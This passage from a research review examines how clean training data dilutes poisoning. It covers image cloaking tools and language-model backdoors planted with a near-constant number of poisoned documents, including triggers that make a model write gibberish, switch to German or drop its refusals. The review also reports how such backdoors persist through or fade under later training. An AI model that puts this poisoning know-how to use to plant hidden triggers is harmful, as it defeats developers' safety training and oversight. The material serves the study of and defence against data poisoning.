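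Radiya-Dixit and colleagues supported their prediction of better models by showing that such models already existed. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, failed against a recogniser that the team built from CLIP, which OpenAI released the same month. The argument doesn't rule out a cloak that fools all future models. But the tracker needs only one model that defeats the cloak, and the user can't test her cloak on a model she has never seen. Shan and colleagues had conceded that Fawkes was not future-proof. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the tool could leave some people worse off by leading them to publish photographs they would otherwise have kept offline.

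### Cloaks for an artist's style

Image generators created a similar problem for artists. Someone can fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, on about 20 pictures by one artist and then request new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts cloaking to prevent this. A generator's features describe everything in a picture, including objects, layout and colour, so most of the small pixel changes in a cloak like Fawkes's affect things other than style. Glaze therefore first redraws the artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then searches for a small change to the original's pixels that brings its features close to those of the redrawn version. Because both versions show the same scene, the change mainly affects the features that describe style.

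The Glaze team fine-tuned a model on each artist's work, then showed other artists four imitations beside four originals and asked how well the protection had worked. Without cloaks, 4.6% of them rated it successful or very successful. That share was 93.3% when every picture was cloaked and 87.2% when only a quarter were. Glaze therefore lost about six percentage points when 75% of the art was clean, whereas Fawkes lost more than 60 when 15% of the photographs were clean.

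Shan and colleagues give two reasons why generators are more sensitive to cloaks than classifiers are. A classifier changes its answer only when the features cross a boundary between two names, but any shift in what a generator has learned about a style shows up in its pictures. An imitation also has to be good to be useful, so the cloak protects the artist even if the generator only produces a muddle of two styles.

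A third reason is probably that the two kinds of model receive different inputs. A face-recognition model receives a photograph, and clean photographs occupy their own region of feature space, so for Fawkes the cloaked share of the training data relevant to that input was close to zero. A generator receives the artist's name, which the captions attach to both cloaked and clean pictures, so the cloaked share for that input is 25%.

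A 25% share is still not enough to explain 87.2%. A generator that reproduced the mixture exactly would draw in the wrong style about a quarter of the time, so a random set of four imitations would include at least one in the wrong style with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Even if every artist called the protection successful after seeing one such picture, the success rate would be only 68%. The generator therefore probably blends the two styles in most of its pictures, as Shan and colleagues expected.

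The result is less reassuring for artists than it looks, because it assumes that the imitator trains on the whole mixture. Each artist in the tests had 26 to 34 pictures, and the team fine-tuned on 80% of them. With a quarter of those cloaked, about 16 to 20 clean pictures remained, close to the number an imitator needs. An imitator who trained only on work posted before Glaze came out in March 2023 would avoid the cloaks. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for established artists, because many people have already downloaded their older work.

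Time helps artists more than it helps people who want to hide their faces. Over 40% of the surveyed artists who already had work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year. Cloaking that new work would bring the cloaked share above 20% after one year. More than 81% said that their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old styles. The argument of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues relies on faces staying much the same, so it may apply less to artists, whose styles can change.

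### One concept in a very large corpus

Glaze is meant for small fine-tuning sets, while *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the base model, which a company trains on hundreds of millions of images. It is designed to deter companies from scraping art without permission by spoiling what a model draws for a chosen word. This is feasible because even a huge corpus contains few images of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, 92% of nouns each appear in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images.

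To make a model draw cats when someone asks for dogs, the algorithm takes real photographs of dogs with captions about dogs and alters each photograph slightly so that its features match those of a computer-generated cat. Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out. The altered pictures all push the model in the same direction because their captions focus on dogs and their features are matched to those of typical cats.

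Shan and colleagues measured success as the percentage of generated images that a classifier did not recognise as the requested concept. Success was 70–80% with 50 altered images and over 84% with 200. A cruder attack, which paired cat pictures with dog captions, needed 500 to 1,000 images. Glaze's perturbations needed about 800, so its tolerance of clean data in small fine-tuning sets did not carry over to base models.

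The number of altered images needed for 90% success rose linearly with the number of clean images related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of that number. Success therefore depended on the proportion of altered images among those related to the concept. In contrast, about 250 documents were enough for the language-model backdoors in the next section, even in corpora of very different sizes. The 2% figure is only a rough guide. When the team trained a model from scratch on a million images, each concept had an average of 2,260 related clean images, 2% of which is about 45, but 50 altered images usually gave less than 90% success.

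"Related" images include more than those whose captions contain the exact word. The number of images of a concept and its near-synonyms predicted the attack's difficulty better than the number for the word alone. The damage also spread to neighbouring concepts. With 200 altered images, the attack's success rate averaged 96% on the targeted concept, 94% on its closest neighbours and 5% on distant concepts. This is some of the best evidence on which inputs a model treats as similar, which can't be worked out from the mixture formula.

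Clean data from earlier training had much less effect. Three of the four models had already been pretrained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept before the team trained them on 100,000 more images. About 100 altered images were enough to take over a concept, equal to roughly 0.01% of the related images from pretraining. If the new images had the same mix of subjects as a pretraining set of 600 million, only about 160 of them were clean images related to the concept. The altered images would then have made up more than a third of the relevant images in that stage.

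Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 images altered by Nightshade, then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. By the same estimate, only about 330 of those clean images would have been related to the poisoned concept, fewer than the number of altered images. The test suggests that general training does not quickly undo this kind of change, but it doesn't show how many clean pictures of dogs would repair the model.

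### Mixed sets in later work

Newer image generators have replaced most of the models in these experiments, and recent work on cloaks has focused on personalisation. In DreamBooth, the most common personalisation method, a user fine-tunes a generator on a handful of pictures of one subject and ties them to a rare word in the prompt. With so few pictures, even one clean photograph makes up a large share of the fine-tuning data.

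In *PersGuard*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared four perturbation methods on sets in which every picture, all but one, or only one was perturbed. Protection dropped sharply as soon as a set included clean pictures. They also fine-tuned on other, unperturbed pictures of the same subjects. The similarity between the generated images and the real subject, where 1 means identical features, was then 0.88 or 0.89 for all four methods, compared with 0.42 to 0.71 when the training pictures were perturbed. This is expected, because a perturbation can't affect a model that never trains on it.

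Liu and colleagues propose building the protection into the generator instead. Before releasing the model, the company trains it so that fine-tuning on a protected subject produces something else, such as a rabbit in place of a particular dog. On unseen pictures of protected subjects, the best version reduced the similarity to 0.56. This protection doesn't depend on perturbations in the user's pictures, so clean photographs dilute it much less, but anyone can avoid it by fine-tuning a different model.

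*Location Matters* (2026) reports a gentler decline for a newer perturbation on DreamBooth portraits. When all the training photographs were protected, a face detector found no face in 93% of the generated images. That figure fell to 88% with three quarters of the photographs protected and 69% with half. With a quarter protected, it was still higher than for some less visible perturbations at full coverage, which reached 2% at most.

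The disagreement with PersGuard may come partly from the different measures. Liu and colleagues measured resemblance to the subject, while the face detector only shows whether an image is badly spoiled. Spoiling images is easier because, as Shan and colleagues argued for Glaze, a generator has to get everything right to produce a good picture. But spoiling images protects the person in the photographs only weakly. At 50% coverage, 31% of the generated images still contained a detectable face, and someone who wants a fake portrait can generate dozens and keep the best.

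The percentage of pictures that are cloaked can also overstate the protection. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, found that the same method at the same strength protected some artworks far better than others, and the differences exceeded the random variation between fine-tuning runs. An artist who has cloaked all her work may therefore still have some pictures that affect fine-tuning almost as clean ones would. Their tool uses a short trial to predict how well each picture will be protected, and warns the artist when no available setting is likely to be enough.

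The argument about later models has held up for image generators too. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) made cloaks for portraits using Stable Diffusion 1.5, then personalised SDXL, a later model with a different design, on the same cloaked pictures. They scored how often the generated images contained a detectable face and how closely it resembled the subject, so a lower score means better protection. On SDXL, unprotected photographs scored 0.662. The five older methods they tested scored between 0.685 and 0.701, so they gave no protection, although all five had lowered the score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team's own method scored 0.461 on SDXL and 0.070 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Park and colleagues also report that, before fine-tuning, people can remove most of the protection provided by every method they tested. They protected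 all four photographs of each subject in every experiment, so the effect of a single clean photograph on the strongest of these methods is still unknown.

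## Backdoors planted by a fixed number of documents

Nightshade needed more altered images as the clean data grew because its targets were ordinary words. An attacker planting a backdoor can instead invent a string as the trigger, the feature of the input that switches the behaviour on. No clean document contains that string, so 100% of the documents that do are poisoned, whatever the size of the corpus.

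Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed in 2024 that the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an attack requires a fixed share, larger models are harder to attack, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply more documents. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

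### Seventy-two pretraining runs

The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which brought the smallest corpus down to 6 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the corpus. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

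Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short tag that served as the trigger, and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the tag and behave normally without it. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 test excerpts with and without the tag, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is given the text before it, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 was enough to indicate noticeably damaged text.

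With 250 documents, the tag raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the share fell by a factor of more than 20, the effect did not shrink. The smallest model was the least affected. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the others, in the curves that Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published with its summary.

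The same curves show when each backdoor appeared. Perplexity after the tag stayed low until a model had processed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, then climbed steeply. For the 600-million-parameter model, the climb began after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents may have failed because they ended at about the point where perplexity began to climb in the others.

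The comparison across model sizes is weak evidence because larger models trained on more clean data but also tend to learn from fewer examples. Clean data could therefore have diluted the poison in the 13-billion-parameter model while faster learning made up for it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may have had this effect. The runs with half and double the data are better evidence because the model stays the same, but they cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

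### Changing the mixture

To test a different behaviour, the team planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-looking words. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a published checkpoint halfway through its training. They trained it for 300 more steps, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% between runs. The attack success rate was the percentage of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model switched language. It depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. Runs with a lower poisoned share trained on more clean text before reaching a given number of poisoned samples, but the extra clean text made little difference.

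When more of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor. A training algorithm updates the model once per batch, and a Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The spacing of the poisoned batches had little effect. The team hypothesizes that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A batch with 512 poisoned samples still produces only one update, so most of those samples would add little. The hypothesis is untested, but if it also holds for safety data, a developer with a fixed set of examples may get more from them by spreading them over many batches. A few hundred documents scattered at random through a web-sized corpus will mostly fall into separate batches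 anyway.

Clean data from earlier in pretraining made no clear difference either. The team took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Four poisoned batches were enough for a high attack success rate in all three.

### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

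The fine-tuning experiments cover a much wider range. Souly and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, and trained it to comply when a trigger followed the request. Each poisoned sample contained a harmful question, the trigger and a harmful answer. The team added an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, and filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned samples. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

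An automated search for a formula that fits these results gave

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β (beta) the number of poisoned samples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is why the paper's title has "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the range they tested.

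GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In the dataset of 1,000, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20, so the number can change a lot from one training set-up to another.

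In the Llama experiments, nearly all the extra clean data was harmless instructions, which bear little resemblance to the poisoned samples. Each run had as many refusals as poisoned samples, so none tested a few poisoned samples against thousands of refusals. The German experiment is a better test of dilution by similar data because its clean samples were the same sort of questions as the poisoned ones, but without the trigger and with English answers. Clean data that resembles the poison may even help a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such data can strengthen a trait tied to a trigger if there are enough poisoned examples.

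### Clean data that comes afterwards

All the clean data in those comparisons was mixed with the poison or came before it. Clean training after the poison has ended does weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia with poison until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The rate declined slowly, by an amount that depended on how they had spread the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They tried only three mixtures, too few to tell which way of spreading poison makes a backdoor last. In another run, with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training produced a similar drop.

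Clean training also made that backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. This soon became rare, while the real trigger still often worked. A developer who tested the model then would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Llama lost its backdoor more completely. When training began with all the poisoned samples and their matching refusals, the 100,000 clean samples that followed brought the attack success rate down almost to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned samples. The same amount of clean data made hardly any difference when it was mixed in with the poisoned samples.

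One result on the order of training data remains unexplained. Twenty poisoned samples could plant a backdoor in Llama at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, so the clean fine-tuning in between must have made the backdoor harder to learn. With a shorter period of clean fine-tuning beforehand, fewer poisoned samples were enough. In Pythia, the amount of earlier clean pretraining had no such effect.

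Clean data aimed at the unwanted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster than general clean data. After GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor were trained on 100 German questions with English answers, the attack success rate fell below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced it almost to zero. Developers can prepare such examples only if they already suspect what the hidden behaviour is. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may also have been unusually easy to remove, because fine-tuning services probably adjust only a small number of parameters.

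The evidence on whether backdoors survive a full post-training process is mixed. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through one. They cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but who had planted those backdoors after pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor from pretraining could survive entirely clean post-training. The backdoor was far weaker when poison made up 0.0005% of the corpus than at 0.1%, and it grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

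### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A near-constant count of poisoned documents seems to contradict a theory in which clean data protects a model. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how much poison any training method can withstand. Suppose the most data-efficient method needs n clean samples to predict the correct label for some input. They conjecture that, with a training set of N samples, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples, up to a constant factor (written Θ(N/n)), and still get that input right.

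The formal version assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete samples as well as insert them. By changing an average of Θ(N/n) samples, this attacker can reduce the chance of a correct prediction to 1/|Y|, which is the same as guessing at random among the |Y| possible labels. Intuitively, if N/n of the N samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples contains one poisoned sample on average, so a learner that needs n clean samples to learn the task may not get them.

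A defence called deep partition aggregation comes close to this limit. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each inserted sample goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. With N/n parts of n samples each, the models are mostly right, and an attacker has to corrupt a sizeable fraction of the parts to change the outcome. Wang and colleagues tested this link between data efficiency and robustness on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs. They used better data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) so that each model could learn from fewer originals. The number of poisoned images that the vote could provably withstand doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on the traffic signs, at about the same accuracy.

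Under the conjecture, clean data protects a model because n depends on the task, while N depends on the size of the dataset. If a task needs 1,000 clean samples, a training set of 100,000 can tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned samples, and a training set of 10 million can tolerate on the order of 10,000. The tolerable share stays at about 1/n, much as under the older percentage assumption.

Wang and colleagues have proved the conjecture only for some simple classification problems. The conjecture also concerns an attack on a single known input. As *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out, an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy must use the same poison to cause errors on many inputs, so the conjecture may overestimate what such an attacker can do.

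### Why clean data does not cover a rare trigger

Part of the apparent contradiction disappears because N/n is the most that the best possible defence could tolerate, and ordinary training can tolerate much less. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Gao and colleagues which suggests that a defence exists whenever the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the dataset, as it would if the number stayed at 250. But a vote among language models, each trained on a separate part of the dataset, would need a very large amount of data. If the 250 documents all fell into different parts, the developer would need more than 500 parts to outvote them. Splitting 260 billion tokens that way leaves about half a billion for each model, less than a tenth of the smallest corpus in the pretraining experiments.

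The rest arises because n can differ from one input to another. In one of the cases that Wang and colleagues proved, a learner has to memorise labels for m equally common, unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m samples to have a good chance of encountering a particular input. The attacker has to change about N/m samples, which is also the average number of times that input occurs in the training set. If an input never occurs in the clean data, and no other input gives any information about it, then no value of n is large enough, so N/n is effectively zero and adding more clean data of the same kind would not help.

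A prompt with a trigger is a less extreme case. Clean data teaches the model a great deal about the ordinary text in the prompt but nothing about the invented tag. Ignoring the tag and writing gibberish after it fit the clean documents equally well. Only the poisoned documents favour one over the other, so another billion clean documents would add no direct evidence against the backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe this as "learning two classifiers in one", in which the model follows the true rule on normal inputs and the attacker's rule on the others. They prove that the attack can't succeed if the model has no spare capacity for the second rule.

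None of this explains why 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few, but *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial mechanism. It studies a single artificial neuron, simple enough to analyse exactly, and calculates how far a trigger must shift the input when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron's internal features are fixed, the required shift grows as π^(−1/2). If the neuron can adapt a feature to the trigger, it grows only as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger would have to shift the input ten times as far in the first case and about three times as far in the second. Small image classifiers showed the same difference between fixed and learned features.

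This helps explain why tiny shares of poisoned data can work in modern networks. It doesn't explain a constant count, because in this model a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of the data, and Souly and colleagues used the same tag in every corpus. The calculation also treats the data as unlimited, so its result doesn't depend on the number of poisoned samples. The hypothesis about successive updates fits the constant count better, but nobody has derived the figure of 250 from it.

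### How far the result extends

The planted behaviours (writing gibberish, switching language and dropping a refusal) were simple to describe and detect. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. According to Anthropic, earlier work found that backdoors that insert vulnerable code or bypass safeguards are harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish.

The triggers were strings that rarely occur in normal text. If the trigger were a common phrase, the number of poisoned documents needed would probably grow with the corpus, as it did for Nightshade. Honesty is also a common topic, so a developer who adds 250 documents about it can't expect them to have the effect that 250 documents had on a model's response to an invented tag.

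The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. One of the DeepSeek-V4 models reportedly trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than 120 times as many, and 250 documents would make up about 0.0000013% of that corpus. Nothing in the trend up to 260 billion tokens suggests that the attack would fail at 32 trillion, but no experiment has tested it at that scale. It is also unclear whether the number of documents is the right measure of the attack's size. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could get one page into a corpus could make the page longer, but the experiments did not compare one long document with many short ones.

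Some hidden behaviours do depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

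## Facts that a model ignores below a threshold share

Experiments with invented facts give some of the clearest evidence that the share of training data devoted to a set of facts can matter more than how many times a model sees each one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes training language models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies and measuring how many of the biographical facts they could recall. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of them, even after training on each one thousands of times.

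### Invented people in web text

Each biography lists attributes of a fictional person, such as a date of birth, a university and an employer. The values are random, so a model can't infer one person's employer from anyone else's and has to memorise every fact separately. The researchers trained models ranging from 70 million parameters to the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion versions of Pythia on mixtures of web text and biographies, with biographies making up a share r.

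They found two abrupt changes, which they call phase transitions. At a fixed r, models below a critical size recalled almost no biographies, while models above it recalled most of them. At a fixed model size, recall was close to zero below a critical r and rose rapidly above it. The critical size is larger when r is smaller, so no single value of r is enough for every model.

To separate the effect of the share from that of the number of exposures, the researchers extended the low-share runs until the 70-million-parameter model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and a 410-million-parameter model about 200 times. Recall barely improved. At high shares, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as would be expected if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower shares, the training needed grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

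Another comparison changed only the clean data, so the model was trained on each fact the same number of times in all three conditions. Accuracy was 0.51%, 39.68% and 87.07%, which is strong evidence of dilution.

### How a limited model spends its capacity

The paper attributes the thresholds to how a model allocates its limited capacity. A model can typically store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), or 140 to 280 million bits for a model with 70 million parameters. A large web corpus contains far more. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so an ideal learner would use each bit of capacity where it lowers that average most. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) provides some independent evidence that models make this kind of trade-off. It found that memorisation levels off near a model's capacity, and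 that with still more data, general knowledge replaces details of individual texts.

Let M be the model's total capacity and m the part that it uses for biographies. In simplified form, the loss on the mixture is

r · (L₀ − b·m) + (1 − r) · (C + A·(M − m)^(−α)).

The first part is the loss on biographies. It starts at L₀ and falls by b for each bit of capacity until the model has stored all the facts. The drop per bit is constant because the facts are unrelated and equally common. The second part is the loss on web text, which falls by less with each added bit. C is the loss that no model can avoid, and the constants A and α (alpha) describe how quickly the rest shrinks as capacity grows.

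Now suppose the model stores no biographies and moves one bit of capacity to them from web text. The loss on the mixture falls by r·b because of the biographies and rises by about (1−r)·α·A·M^(−(α+1)) because of the web text. If the rise is larger, the best choice is to store no biographies at all. Moving more capacity would only make things worse, since each further bit taken from web text costs more than the last. The critical share r* is the point where the two effects are equal:

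r*/(1 − r*) = (α·A/b) · M^(−(α+1)).

The formula also explains why recall rises so abruptly. Suppose all the biographies would fit into a tenth of the model's capacity. With α = 0.283, raising the odds r/(1−r) about 14% above the critical value is enough for the best allocation to include every biography. If r stays fixed and the model grows instead, all the capacity beyond the critical size goes to biographies until all of them are stored.

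For small shares, the critical share is roughly proportional to M^(−(α+1)). The predicted value of α+1 was 1.283, and the measured value was 1.152. Suppose the critical share is 20% for a 70-million-parameter model, which is odds of 1 to 4. For a model ten times as large, the predicted exponent implies odds about 19 times lower, or a critical share of 1.3%. The measured exponent implies 1.7%. A developer who tried a 5% share on the small model would conclude that the documents were useless, although the larger model could learn them.

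### Making each fact more common

The value of b depends on how many facts the dataset contains. If a dataset keeps its share of the mixture but covers half as many people, each person appears twice as often, and storing a fact about that person lowers the loss twice as much. The researchers therefore tried discarding a random part of the knowledge dataset while keeping its share fixed. They also tried rewriting the facts more compactly and adding these versions to the dataset, again without raising its share, so that each fact appeared more often. Both methods increased the number of facts that models learned when the dataset's share was low.

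In the example above, a dataset with a 15% share is below the 20% threshold, so the model would learn almost nothing from the full set. Discarding half of the people halves the critical odds and lowers the threshold to about 11%, and the model can then learn most of the remaining half. A developer who adds synthetic documents about AI may face the same choice between covering many points once and repeating a few.

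However, rewriting facts in a second format may take up extra model capacity. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes models that learned about 15,000 synthetic people from biographies and from questions and answers. The two formats competed for capacity even though they contained the same facts. The compact versions might still be worth including because they are short, but a model may store a fact separately for each format even when the versions agree.

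Marking the useful documents is another option. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested mixtures that were seven-eighths junk. When the junk resembled random knowledge, models stored much less of the useful knowledge unless they trained for much longer. Adding a special token to the useful documents, much like starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org", recovered part of the loss. With the token and 300 exposures, models stored about as much per parameter as they did with 100 exposures and no junk. Longer training helped here, unlike in the low-share biography runs, perhaps because a one-eighth share was above the threshold for these models.

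### Rare rules in larger and smaller models

The closest independent test used rules instead of biographies. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted short sequences of two tokens and an answer into the ordinary text. In one task the answer depended on a hidden order among 100 tokens, and in the other on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They held out half of the 10,000 possible examples for testing, so a model could do well only by learning the rule.

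The examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the rare tasks. The team had predicted this from a simpler regression problem, in which they proved that a model with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. Utility is a task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature explains within that task. A full model can therefore learn a rare feature only by dropping the least useful common one, much as biographies and web text compete for capacity. Training the regression models up to ten times longer did not improve the result.

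Huang and colleagues also found that the spacing of examples can affect learning even when their total number is fixed. They compared runs that inserted one example per batch with runs that inserted examples in groups separated by longer gaps. Small gaps made almost no difference, but larger ones made the task harder to learn. They attribute this to forgetting. In a small model, updates from ordinary text undo what the model learned from a rare task before the next example arrives, while a larger model keeps some of it and can build on it.

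Measurements of the updates support this. The team used cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, to compare the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve performance on the task. For the neurons most involved in the task, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the small model, the ordinary updates moved these neurons along the task direction at random and overwhelmed the signal from the task.

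### Sharp thresholds and gradual curves

Recall rises more gradually for facts in real corpora. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) asked released models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Among 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, recall quality followed an S-shaped curve that depended on model size and the number of scholarly works about the topic. These two variables explained 60% of the variation.

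A topic's curve can be gradual even if each fact has a threshold. Every topic contains some famous papers and many obscure ones, so as models grow, more of its papers pass the threshold and the average rises smoothly. Smith and colleagues assume this in their theory, but their data can't confirm it because they measured how common each topic was, not how common each paper was. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts they learn and forget.

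Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, start from the same budgeting idea, but their formula has no threshold. They trained models on mathematics and general knowledge and compared how much a medium and a large model improved over a small one. The large model's improvement was about 2.4 times the medium model's for mathematics and 4.3 times for knowledge, which suggests that extra capacity does not go to all subjects in equal proportion. Their formula predicted losses better than two earlier ones, and they used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters.

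The difference comes from what each theory assumes about the data. Li and colleagues assume diminishing returns within every subject, so the first small amount of capacity given to a subject is extremely valuable, and every subject gets some. Biographies lack these easy early gains because each fact is as hard to store as the next and doesn't help the model predict the others. Most real documents have both general patterns and isolated details. If the budgeting account is right, a model could learn the style and main message of a small set of documents while missing nearly all of their specific facts.

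### Why a fixed count was enough for backdoors

These results seem hard to reconcile with those for backdoors, where 250 documents were enough at every corpus size that Souly and colleagues tested. Too little repetition can't explain the difference, because the 70-million-parameter model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still failed, while each backdoor was learned from a few hundred examples of one pattern.

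The amount of information is a more plausible explanation, because a backdoor is one simple rule while every biography adds new facts. But a threshold also appeared in the biography experiments when a task that follows a single rule replaced the biographies. Similarly, small models failed to learn the rules in the OLMo experiments when those rules were rare. Specifying an order among 100 tokens takes only about 525 bits, a tiny fraction of what even a 4-million-parameter model can store. A rule's small size alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

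In the budgeting account, whether a model learns something depends on how much it lowers the total loss per bit of capacity. A backdoor may lower the loss a lot per bit because its rule is short and the 250 poisoned documents are long, totalling about 420,000 tokens. At the lowest frequency in the OLMo experiments, a full run contained about 5,000 examples, 20 times as many, but they totalled only about 15,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because a model can also recognise gibberish from its first few tokens without having learned the trigger.

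Spare capacity could also matter. The smallest model in the backdoor experiments had 600 million parameters, more than either model in the extended biography runs. From that model to the largest, the share of poisoned text fell by a factor of about 22, but the critical share should have fallen by a factor of about 52 with the predicted exponent, or 35 with the measured one. If the poisoned share was above the critical share for the smallest model, it would have been further above it for the largest, so this comparison fits the budgeting account and a constant count equally well.

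The comparisons that kept the model fixed are stronger evidence against the account, but they are not decisive. The pretraining runs varied the corpus too little, and even the largest fine-tuning set contained little information compared with what an 8-billion-parameter model can hold. If a simple rule started far above its threshold, neither test is likely to have pushed it below.

Forgetting between examples might explain why the OLMo and backdoor results differ. In the OLMo experiments, the longest gap between examples was 100 batches, or about 420 million tokens. In the backdoor experiments, poisoned documents were on average 48 million tokens apart for the smallest model and about a billion for the largest, yet the backdoor still worked. Ordinary text never contains the invented tag, so training on it may leave most of what the model has learned about the tag intact. The OLMo tasks used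 tokens from the normal vocabulary, and training on ordinary text kept changing how the model represented them.

The existing experiments can rule out repetition as the explanation, but they can't distinguish between the amount of information, spare capacity and forgetting, because they differ in model size, behaviour and example length. A cleaner test would plant the same backdoor in a 70-million-parameter model and keep adding web text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. If the backdoor disappeared once those documents fell below some share of the mixture, but reappeared in a larger model trained on the same mixture, the 250-document result would hold only for models with enough spare capacity.

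## Hidden traits that clean data can weaken or strengthen

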